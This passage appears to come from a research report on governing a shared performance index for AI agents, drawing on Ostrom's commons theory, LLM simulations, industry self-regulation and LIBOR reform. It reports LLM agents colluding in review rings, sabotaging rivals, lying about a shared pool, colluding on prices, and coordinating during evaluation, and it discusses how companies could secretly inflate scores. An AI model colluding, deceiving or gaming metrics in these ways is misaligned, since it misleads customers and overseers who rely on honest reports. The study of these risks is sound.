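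Nested levels suit software because programs can apply several layers of rules consistently. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes such layers for agents that run buildings. The higher rules would bind every agent and be harder to amend. Separate software would block a forbidden command before it took effect, instead of punishing the agent later. Ghoroghi adds that this checker can make mistakes and needs governing too. The proposal is an untested research agenda. Only part of it would carry over to an index, because software can block a company's fourth test submission in a month but not gaming that it fails to detect.

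Having several competing indices could also help. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that competition within a group may favour selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones. Companies on a trusted index would win customers from those on a ruined one, so they would have a reason to protect that advantage.

Agents that meet on the open internet have so far built few institutions for governing themselves. Ruan checked Moltbook and the wider OpenClaw agent ecosystem against a list of 64 institutional functions and found at most 19% of them in place. The list comes from a sociological theory and Ruan did the scoring, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

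### Governing a harm instead of a harvest

Ostrom derived her principles by studying resources that people want to preserve. Zhou and Ianchenko asked whether the same principles help communities contain a shared harm, such as bugs in the Linux kernel. They compared these bugs with electronic waste under the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty that 191 parties have ratified.

For Linux, they read 53 email discussions from 2025 in which maintainers, the people responsible for parts of the code, rejected a proposed change. They found evidence of all eight principles in these discussions and in documents about how the project is run. Maintainers check every change before it enters the kernel. When they reject one, they most often suggest a fix, but they ban people who repeatedly act in bad faith. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs, the project's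 leaders banned everyone with an email address from that university and reversed its earlier contributions. Contributors can argue back, and in four cases they got a rejection overturned.

The Basel Convention does much worse. It treats a shipment as either legal or illegal but has no body to enforce the distinction. More than half of its parties failed to report harmonised statistics in 2013. Exporters can pass off waste as used goods because the line between the two is unclear. Local arrangements in Brazil achieved better compliance than the international rules did. Waste-picking cooperatives there negotiated prices and logistics directly with buyers.

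Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that systems contain harm better when they follow more of the principles. Their evidence is thin, since they rely on two main cases and acknowledge that they didn't measure the overall effect of either system. A sample of rejected changes also can't show how many bad ones the maintainers let through. And Linux isn't purely self-governing, because its founder, Linus Torvalds, can reject any change the maintainers accept.

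An index is probably more like the trade in electronic waste than like Linux. Linux maintainers can read a change before it does any harm, and can remove it later. In an index, gaming is mixed with real performance, as broken computers are mixed with working ones in export shipments, and a company can describe almost any method of raising its score as an improvement.

### Where an index differs from a lake

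Fishers can notice a decline by weighing their catch, but the operator of an index has to learn how much the agents really help their customers to find out how informative the index is. An index could therefore lose a quarter of its information before anyone had good evidence of a decline. Suppose a second marketplace starts hiring from the index, and the share of variance explained falls from 68% to 50%, as in the earlier illustration. By a standard approximation, the operator would have to measure the true quality of about 190 agents before the change and 190 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

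Fishers can also agree on a sustainable catch, because a lake produces a certain surplus of fish each year. There is no equivalent sustainable level of gaming, because the harm depends on which agents game and how much they differ.

For the same reason, restraint by one agent doesn't always help. Suppose all five agents in the first table of this report add 20 points to their scores, which still explain 88% of the variance in welfare. Then E, the best agent, stops gaming, and customers don't know it. E's score falls from 107 to 87, which puts it in second place, one point ahead of the second-worst agent, and the share of variance explained falls to 44%. A fishing community can build up cooperation one member at a time because each fisher who takes less leaves more fish, but an index may get worse until more agents stop gaming.

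A metric also recovers differently from a lake, which takes time to refill. If all agents stopped gaming tomorrow, the next set of scores would be informative at once, though the operator would have to replace any test tasks that agents had already learned to recognise. Customers' trust might take even longer to return. It always recovers in Winfree and McCluskey's model but may not in Tirole's, and it is an open question which model better describes an index of AI agents.

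### Ostrom's principles as a program

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) turned the first six principles into rules that software can execute. They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events.

Suppose the rules entitle an agent to four units of a resource and it takes six. A member acting as monitor reports this, and the agent's count of offences rises from zero to one. Another member, the head, now has the power to suspend the agent's right to request resources. After a second offence, the community may expel it. The agent can appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, the head removes the sanction and subtracts the offence from the count.

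Pitt and his co-authors then simulated communities using different subsets of the principles. The simulated agents complied with the rules to different degrees, and monitoring used up some of the shared resource. The principles helped communities last and keep their members. Pitt and his co-authors conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. That conclusion is too strong even for the simulation, which left out the last two of the eight principles. If the other six were sufficient, those two can't have been necessary.

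The simulation shows that a computer can run such an institution, but only under conditions that an index doesn't meet. Its monitor never makes a mistake, and detecting an offence only requires comparing the amount an agent took with the amount it was allowed. An auditor of the index knows the score but can only estimate the quality that should have earned it. Appeals would therefore matter much more for an index, but in this program the head hears appeals against its own sanctions. The researchers describe the procedure as simple and say that others could refine it.

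### Language models with a lake to share

Unlike Pitt's agents, which followed rules written by their programmers, language models can discuss what the rules should be. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what each of them caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below five tons. If the lake starts full, the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely.

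The researchers tested 15 models, all now old. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Most models never sustained it that long. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, which fits what Ostrom reported about people.

One version replaced the lake with a river. The agents owned factories, and each pallet of goods they produced polluted 1% of the water, while the clean water doubled every month. The mathematics was the same, but the models did worse. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the river was harder because agents had to relate two quantities, goods and clean water, instead of thinking only about fish. An agent on an index would have to relate its own gaming to other agents' gaming, to the information left in the scores and to customers' trust.

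The agents did significantly better after a prompt based on universalization, a kind of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which was the sustainable catch. The prompt therefore gave agents a calculated limit as well as a moral reason to respect it. Either could explain the improvement, but nobody could supply an equivalent limit for an index.

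To test whether cooperation would survive a disruption, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle down for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to care only about its own profit. In some runs, the others talked the newcomer into taking less, but survival still fell from 53% to 33% overall. With 15 runs in each condition, the difference is only three runs.

Good relations can help agents hold back from overusing a shared resource. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. In 10 of 12 comparisons, groups of three agents on good terms clearly protected the resource better than groups on bad terms. But compared with groups told nothing about their relations, good terms helped some models and hurt others. When agents debated questions with a correct answer,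 friendly groups were usually less accurate than groups with no stated relations, and some agreed more often on wrong answers. Friendliness may therefore help the members of a community that governs an index to hold back, but it could also make them worse at judging whether the scores still mean anything.

### Agents that write their own laws

In GovSim, agents could make promises but not binding rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds binding rules in a version called GovSim-SelfGovern. After each harvest, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program. Software tests the law on a copy of the simulation and shows the agents what it would do. If a majority votes for it, the law runs in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group.

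Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, so the five together need 35. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, at three levels of supply. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without an agent starving, with 40 runs per cell.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
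|---|---|---|
| Ample (up to 50 units per round) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if agents save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little (falling to 28 units per round) | 0% | 2.5% |

With ample fish, making laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The two versions had different outcomes in 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, and the version with laws did better in 12 of these. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time. After Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, the figure was 21%.

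When fish were scarce, a group could survive by removing one agent, since a lake that yields 28 units can feed four. The agents knew this but rarely voted for it. About 17% of all proposals would have removed an agent that the preview named, and only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Agents almost never voted to remove themselves, and the agents that would have stayed rarely voted for removal either.

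The wording of the ballot made a large difference. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and had the models vote on different versions. They approved removing an agent 8% of the time when the preview named that agent, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Showing the voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them mentioned the removal when explaining their vote.

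Companies on an index might behave similarly. If so, they would be more likely to approve penalties for unknown future offenders than to expel a company they already know is cheating. A community should then adopt its sanctions before anyone has been caught. That would also fit Ostrom's experiments, where fines worked best in groups that had chosen them.

An index may also bring in too little work for all the agents, and those that get none have little reason to protect it. In Rehm's simulation, a shared treasury of 100 units raised survival under the worst scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents passed laws to distribute it. Similarly, the companies that benefit most from an accurate index could pay the others to support it. But this extrapolates from agents that faced starvation, and paying every registered agent would attract companies that only wanted the payment.

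A harder obstacle is that Rehm's laws depend on the simulation recording every catch. A law that caps catches at ten units takes effect as soon as it passes. Agents could also pass a law that banned gaming, but the program could not enforce it because it would have no record of how many points came from gaming.

### When one agent has more power

The agents in GovSim all have the same rights, but in a real marketplace one company may be far larger than the rest, or the operator may run its own agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied unequal power with 11 models in groups of four. The design follows a laboratory experiment with human participants, which Ostrom helped create.

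The agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and what remains doubles, up to the original $120. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar the group leaves in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent 1 point but lowers every agent's score by 0.75, including its own.

With equal rights, five of the six models detailed in the main results kept the pool going in every run. One was GPT-4o, which had done so in only about half of its GovSim runs. Restraint is probably easier in this game, so the result isn't a sign that models have become better at it.

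Borah then gave one agent more power in three ways. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit as they do. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the third version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. On average across the 11 models, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. GPT-5 survived every run with a boss and none with either kind of king.

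The case where the king can lie comes closest to a manipulated metric, because the other agents act on a number that a self-interested agent controls. But most of the damage came from the king's right to take everything, and lying added less. O4-mini identified every false announcement in a separate test, yet its groups still collapsed in every run with a lying king. The weaker agents couldn't talk to one another or impose penalties, so they could do little with what they knew. Borah notes that real communities rely on such mechanisms. Because the agents lacked them, the experiment can't show whether Ostrom's principles would have restrained the king.

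It does suggest that a community should keep the power to calculate the scores away from anyone who competes on them.

### A test with a metric

None of the experiments reported here lets agents govern a metric. Even when a king lies about the pool, the simulation records the pool's true size and exactly what each agent took. An experiment on an index would have to hide both.

Such a test could start from the linear model of gaming. Experimenters would give each of several dozen agents a random quality and a random gaming ability, both drawn with a variance of 1. The model predicts that scores would explain 68% of the variance in quality if the agents didn't cooperate, and all of it if none of them gamed. Simulated customers would hire agents according to their scores and spend less after disappointments. Agents would see the scores and their own income, but not how much the others gamed.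 They could pay for audits, which would sometimes be wrong.

Some groups would have no contact, some could only talk, and others could also write rules and vote on them. A fourth set could do all of this and also see exactly how much each agent had gamed, as GovSim agents see every catch. If self-governance worked only when agents could see the gaming, we could learn little about metrics from the successes with fish.

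The experimenters would need to report how informative the scores are, how much the agents earn and the customers' welfare separately, since a rule could raise one without the others. They could also stop all gaming halfway through some runs and measure how long customers take to trust the index again. Rehm's 40 runs per condition would be too few, because a simple comparison of two conditions needs about 70 runs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 52.5% to 75%.

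## When the measured agents protect themselves instead of the metric's users

Self-governance can succeed for the agents and still fail the people who rely on their scores. If fishers limit their catch, both they and their customers end up with more fish. Companies on an index want high scores that customers believe, but customers can believe scores that are wrong. A group that has learned to monitor and punish its members could use those abilities to keep an index trusted without keeping it accurate.

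### A believed index and an accurate one

Suppose the marketplace's customers can also hire a human bookkeeper, who would leave them with a welfare of 75. If nobody games the index, only agents D and E score above 75, and both deliver more than 75. Now suppose all five companies secretly agree to add 20 points to their scores. B's score rises to 86 and C's to 82, so some customers hire them instead of the bookkeeper, although B delivers only 60 and C only 70.

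The agents' ranking stays the same, as in the earlier example of equal inflation. Customers lose because they compare the agents with bookkeepers, who aren't on the index. The companies as a group win work from those bookkeepers.

Customers who knew about the extra 20 points would subtract them, so the companies also have to keep the agreement secret. They could do this the same way they would enforce restraint, by monitoring one another and threatening to suspend any company that talked. They could also suspend a company that reported a fault in the test tasks.

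### The chemical industry's reputation

Firms share a reputation commons when people judge one firm by what another does. King, Lenox and Barnett described this in 2002, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) developed the idea. A careless firm can hurt careful ones, as in the models of collective reputation discussed earlier.

American chemical companies had this problem in the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

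The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on how much a firm could pollute. Firms assessed their own progress, and nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a firm for failing to comply.

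King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme, and these owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers took the emissions reports that firms had to file with the US government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

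Firms in the programme started out dirtier than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly. The gap in yearly improvement was small, about 11% of a standard deviation, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

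The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts accelerated by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them.

The programme's effect on reputation looks better. Barnett and King found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. Members seem to have gained protection from each other's accidents without cleaning up faster than other firms. The smaller spillover doesn't prove the public was wrong, since people may have learned to blame the firm responsible. But King and Lenox argue that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union, can protect its members by influencing perceptions instead of solving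 the problem.

They also describe how membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. The companies on an index could create a similar smoke screen with a fair-play badge that every member displayed.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its founding chairman explained that an event at any US plant would affect every other plant, so "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits the industry's self-regulation with surprising success in transforming nuclear safety.

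The institute's evaluators, some of them from other operators, inspect plants and give them numerical grades. Each year, in a closed session, the operators' chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The grades are confidential, but a bad one can embarrass an operator and cost it money. James Ellis, who ran the institute, listed insurance rates and pressure from the industry among the things that hold operators to account.

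A government regulator also backed the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear companies.

Rees studied one industry in depth, so his account can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute and how much from the regulator or the shock of the accident. Still, operators clearly had a reason to care about the worst plant, because one reckless operator could undo the work of all the others. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a weak-link public good, meaning its level depends on whoever contributes least.

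Nuclear operators have less reason to inflate their grades than AI agents on a public index would, because customers never see the operators' grades. A serious nuclear accident is also hard to hide, whereas an inflated score may never be discovered. The institute is therefore good evidence that peers can enforce quality when a failure is visible and hurts them all, but weak evidence that they would keep a public ranking accurate.

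After the BP oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any new body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The commission later recommended one. It also concluded that the American Petroleum Institute couldn't reliably set safety standards while it was the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. A body that represents companies on an index would have the same conflict if it also designed the tests.

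### Citation cartels

In a citation cartel, journals or authors agree to cite one another to raise their scores. Each member cooperates as long as the others do, like companies that refrain from gaming on the same condition. But the cartel's cooperation makes the metric worse, and journals outside it fall in the rankings.

In 2012, the publishing analyst Phil Davis reported that a 2010 review article in *Medical Science Monitor* had 490 references, 445 of them to papers in another journal, *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 were to papers from 2008 or 2009, the only years that counted towards that journal's 2010 impact factor. Of the other 45 references, 44 were to recent papers in *Medical Science Monitor* itself. Three of the review's four authors were on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*.

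For a journal that had published 300 articles in those two years, 445 extra citations would add about 1.5 to the impact factor. Clarivate now suppresses journals for this practice, which is called citation stacking. Peer pressure is unlikely to stop it, because the people who know about the agreement benefit from it.

### AI agents that review their rivals

Language-model agents can form similar rings when they score each other's work. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an academic conference in which 50 agents wrote papers and reviewed their competitors' papers over ten rounds. They put ten of the agents into two rings of five and told them they belonged to an informal alliance. A reviewer could give an ally's paper the top score, which the researchers call collusion, or mark a rival's paper down by two levels, which they call sabotage. Either act carried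 a 1% chance of an audit, followed by a two-round ban on submitting papers.

Ring members gave their allies the top score about 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the rules. They also marked down rivals far more often than other reviewers did. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity for sabotage when all agents could submit the same number of papers.

| Model | What ring members aimed for | Ring members | Other reviewers |
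|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Their own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | The ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Their own acceptances | 26% | 15% |

A ring of five can gain up to five times as much as a single author from sabotaging a rival, because any member's paper might take the place that opens up when the rival's paper drops out. But much of the difference in sabotage between ring members and single authors remained when the researchers told members to count only their own papers. Simply belonging to a ring seems to have made the models more hostile to outsiders.

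The researchers assigned the rings and listed the dishonest scores among the allowed options, so the models didn't invent these strategies. In a version where DeepSeek agents chose their own allies, they accepted about a fifth of the proposals they received and ended up with about two allies each. They gave those allies the top score in 77 to 86% of reviews. The experiment is good evidence that these models will collude when somebody offers them a low-risk chance, but it gives little evidence about whether they would think of colluding themselves.

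Evidence from other settings suggests that some models need less encouragement. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as hospital logistics, researchers gave two agents a private channel but did not ask them to collude. The channel changed the pair's advantage over the other agents and how collusive their messages looked to a language-model judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another during evaluation that July.

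Collusion can change which papers are accepted without making scores much less informative on average. Li and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, in which simple programs replaced the language models. Sabotage reduced the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion in small rings reduced it by 0.002. But for each 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage changed 0.7%. A few inflated scores near the cut-off can decide which papers are accepted while barely affecting the correlation.

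Larger rings harmed readers more. In a field of 100 agents, a ring of ten reduced the total value of accepted papers by 0.5%, a ring of 50 by 14.8% and a ring of 90 by 41.2%. Small rings mostly hurt the honest authors whose places they took. In the language-model version with DeepSeek, collusion alone had no measurable effect on total value when all agents had the same submission limit.

A ring's success also depended heavily on who chose the reviewers. If a conference draws four reviewers per paper at random from 10,000, a member of a ring of 20 has about a 0.76% chance of getting at least one ally. Such a ring got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When allies could ask to review each other's papers and the conference granted 30% of these requests, the ring got 71% accepted that way.

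Agents can also judge each other fairly well. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents wrote questions, answered them and scored one another's answers. Their scores strongly tracked the correct answers on two standard question sets, although the scores changed when agents could see who had written an answer.

### Seats, audits and exposure

Defenders of self-governance can reply that the measured agents could share control, for example by giving customers votes. In the marketplace example, three of the five companies would gain from an index of pure noise and could outvote the other two. Adding two seats for customers would create a four-to-three majority for accuracy. But customers' representatives can't vote against an agreement they don't know about, and they may depend on the companies for technical advice.

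Independent auditors could help with that. King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should check on firms and impose penalties, and Responsible Care adopted part of this idea by making outside certification mandatory from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

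Certifiers may have checked only whether plants followed the required procedures, in which case a plant could pass and still pollute as much as before. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused the fall.

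Who hires the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Companies on an index could likewise pay for audits through a levy without choosing the auditors. The auditors would measure how well the agents had served customers instead of checking whether each company had a policy against gaming.

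Large groups find it harder to keep a secret together, just as they find it harder to show restraint. If each company independently had a 5% chance per year of revealing the inflation, five companies would have a 77% chance of keeping it secret for a year, but 50 companies would have only an 8% chance. Copies of the same model could be an exception, because they might all keep quiet or all talk.

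A modest chance of detection may not be enough, though. In Li and colleagues' larger simulation, agents who could form unlimited alliances reduced the total value of accepted papers by 40%. When pairs who repeatedly boosted each other had a 30% chance of being caught, the loss was still 35%.

If the operator penalized joint inflation more harshly, for instance by suspending the whole index when it discovers it, the companies would also have more reason to hide what they had done. The operator could avoid this by penalizing the group less when it reports itself. If the companies lose 10 when an outsider discovers the inflation and 4 when they report it themselves, they do better to report once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. If they lose 10 either way, they never have a reason to report.

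### When the two interests coincide

The companies as a group share their customers' interest in an accurate index when they expect to lose more from inaccuracy than they gain. If inflating the index together brings in an extra $100,000 a month and discovery would cost them $1 million in lost business, they do better to stop once the chance of discovery exceeds 10% a month.

That chance depends on how soon customers can judge the work for themselves. A customer may notice within weeks that an agent has sorted her invoices badly, but she might need years to find out that it gave her poor tax advice. Discovery does the agents great harm if customers then leave the marketplace, much as an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against every plant. It does them almost no harm if customers have nowhere else to go.

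The best companies may still want only part of what customers want. D and E would lose work if the ranking of the agents became less accurate, so they have a reason to protect its accuracy. But if every score rose by 20 points, they would keep their lead and might attract customers who would have been better off with a very good bookkeeper. Customers could therefore rely on these companies to protect the ranking but would need their own evidence of how good the agents are.

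## Outside administration and redesign of the metric

An operator that doubts companies will restrain themselves can change the index instead. It can stop letting them run the tests and scoring, charge for the use of the scores, or redesign the index so that companies gain less from gaming it. These remedies don't require the companies to trust one another. Financial regulators tried several of them on an interest rate that banks had gamed for years.

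### How banks gamed LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, trace it to 1969, when a group of London banks introduced it to attract international borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. Banks later used it to set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans.

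A published rate like this is a public good, since anyone can read it without using it up. Borrowers can use it to judge whether a bank's offer is competitive, and investors can use it to check a broker's claim that they got a good price. Banks may introduce a benchmark because it brings in enough extra business to make up for thinner margins. A column on VoxEU notes that governments or central banks may have to provide a benchmark where dealers wouldn't profit from one.

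Each day LIBOR's administrator asked a panel of banks to estimate the rate at which they could borrow, discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, and averaged the rest. The banks didn't have to base their answers on actual loans. For most of LIBOR's history, the banks also ran the metric themselves, because the administrator was their trade association, the British Bankers' Association.

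During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, reporting a high borrowing rate could suggest that a bank was in trouble, and each bank's answer was public. Some banks therefore reported lower rates than they would have had to pay. As in Stein's 1989 model of inflated earnings, a bank that answered honestly while others understated their rates would have looked weaker than it was. The answers were implausibly close together, and later research found a persistent downward bias. Investors used LIBOR to gauge stress in the banking system, so the bias made it less informative during the crisis, when they most needed it.

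The other reason was profit on contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR. With a panel of 16 banks, LIBOR is the average of the middle eight answers. If one of those eight banks raises its answer by 0.01 percentage points and stays in the middle group, LIBOR rises by an eighth of that. A trader who receives three-month LIBOR on $100 billion of contracts then gains about $310,000. Duffie and Stein reproduce messages in which traders at Barclays ask for high or low rates. Sometimes several banks coordinated their answers.

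In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to US and British authorities, and in December UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. Penalties across the industry eventually exceeded $9 billion. The Barclays messages date from 2005 and 2006, so the fine came years after the conduct.

Proving that an individual had cheated was also difficult, because a bank's answer was an opinion about a loan that might never take place. A London jury convicted the former UBS trader Tom Hayes in 2015. The UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction in 2025 because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from deciding whether the submissions reflected a genuine opinion.

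### From estimates to transactions

Duffie and Stein, who both led official groups on reform, recommended basing benchmarks on actual transactions wherever possible. To move such a benchmark, a manipulator has to trade at distorted prices, which can be expensive. But banks rarely lent to each other for three or six months without collateral, so a handful of loans would have set the payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Duffie and Stein therefore proposed counting other unsecured borrowing by banks, and moving many contracts to rates that don't depend on banks' credit.

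Traders were slow to leave LIBOR because each preferred the market where everybody else was trading. Duffie and Stein call this a coordination problem and suggest that policymakers guide the switch. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, who led Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, called for a move away from LIBOR before 2022, as Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* reports. In the US, a private-sector committee supported by the Federal Reserve compared the alternatives. Its criteria included market liquidity and transaction volume, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Transition From LIBOR*.

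The committee chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from overnight loans secured by US government debt. These loans often total more than $1 trillion a day. The last bank panel for dollar LIBOR stopped submitting estimates in June 2023.

SOFR is much harder to manipulate than LIBOR, but it leaves out almost all of the extra interest that lenders charge when banks look risky, which LIBOR included. This is because SOFR is based on loans backed by collateral. A bank could use LIBOR contracts to insure itself against a general rise in banks' borrowing costs, but it can't do this with SOFR. The change worked because many users had only wanted to track general interest rates.

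Users of the marketplace index want to know how good the agents are, and there may be no quantity that is easier to measure and serves them as well. The operator could count how often customers pay to rehire an agent, which costs more to fake than a five-star rating. But a customer may rehire an agent that gave her bad tax advice if she hasn't yet discovered that the advice was bad.

### Making false evidence expensive

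Companies can also fake transactions, so an administrator has to decide how much weight to give each transaction. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) treat a benchmark as an estimate of fair market value based on trades by people whose profits depend on the benchmark. They derive the best linear formula under certain assumptions, and the only one that withstands a particular form of collusion among traders. Their analysis also supports the common practice of using a volume-weighted average price, which weights each trade by its size.

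An average that counts every trade equally is easy to distort with many small trades. An index of customer ratings has the same weakness. Suppose an agent has done 100 jobs worth $500 each, with an average rating of 3.5 stars. It then gets friends to buy 100 jobs for $1 each and give it five stars. If every rating counts equally, its average rises to 4.25. If ratings count in proportion to the price of the job, it stays at about 3.50.

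However, a few large customers can dominate a weighted index, and what suits them may not suit a small business. Duffie and Stein describe a similar trade-off for financial benchmarks. Including more kinds of transactions, or averaging over a longer period, reduces the effect of each false one, but the benchmark may no longer measure what any particular user wants to know.

### Committing to trust a score less

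In the linear model, users give the score the weight that best fits the data, which is 0.68 when gaming ability has a variance of 1. Frankel and Kartik show that someone who can commit to a weight in advance does better with a lower one, because agents then game less.

Suppose the operator assigns the work itself and announces that it will give the score a weight w. Agents respond by adding wγ points and, as before, only differences from the average matter. The operator's estimate of an agent is w times the sum of quality and wγ, which differs from the agent's true quality by

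w²γ − (1 − w) × quality.

The w²γ is gaming that the operator mistakes for quality. The rest is real quality that it overlooks by discounting the score. Since quality and gaming ability are independent and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

| Weight (w) | Error from overlooking quality, (1 − w)² | Error from gaming, w⁴ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
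| 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.026 | 0.386 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Raising w changes the error at a rate of 4w³ − 2(1 − w). At the fixed point of 0.68, 1 − w equals w³, so the rate is 2w³. Because this is positive, a slightly lower weight reduces the error. The error is smallest where 2w³ = 1 − w, at a weight of about 0.59.

The improvement from 0.318 to 0.289 is only 9%. Commitment helps more when worse agents are better at gaming, as in the five-agent example. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming ability, the best committed weight lowers the error from 0.53 to 0.43. In the uncorrelated case, commitment also reduces the average agent's wasted effort from 0.23 to 0.17.

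The operator will be tempted to break its promise once agents have adapted to a weight of 0.59. Their scores then contain less gaming, so the weight that best fits the scores is 1/(1 + 0.59²), or 0.74. Switching to it would cut the error to 0.258. But agents who expect the switch will game more, and the weight then returns to 0.68 and the error to 0.318.

If the operator breaks its promise and agents never believe it again, it gains 0.031 once and loses 0.028 in every later period. By the same calculation as for Hu's two sellers, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the operator values the next period at least 52% as much as this one. A manager who needs good results this quarter might not value it that much. The operator could make the promise harder to break by writing the weight into its contracts with the companies.

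Commitment also requires control over how people use the score. Frankel and Kartik note that when many banks use the same credit data, a bank that underuses the data is at a disadvantage. Colleges that compete for students face the same problem with test scores. The users of a metric therefore face their own social dilemma, because they would all benefit if everyone trusted the score a little less, but each does better by using it fully.

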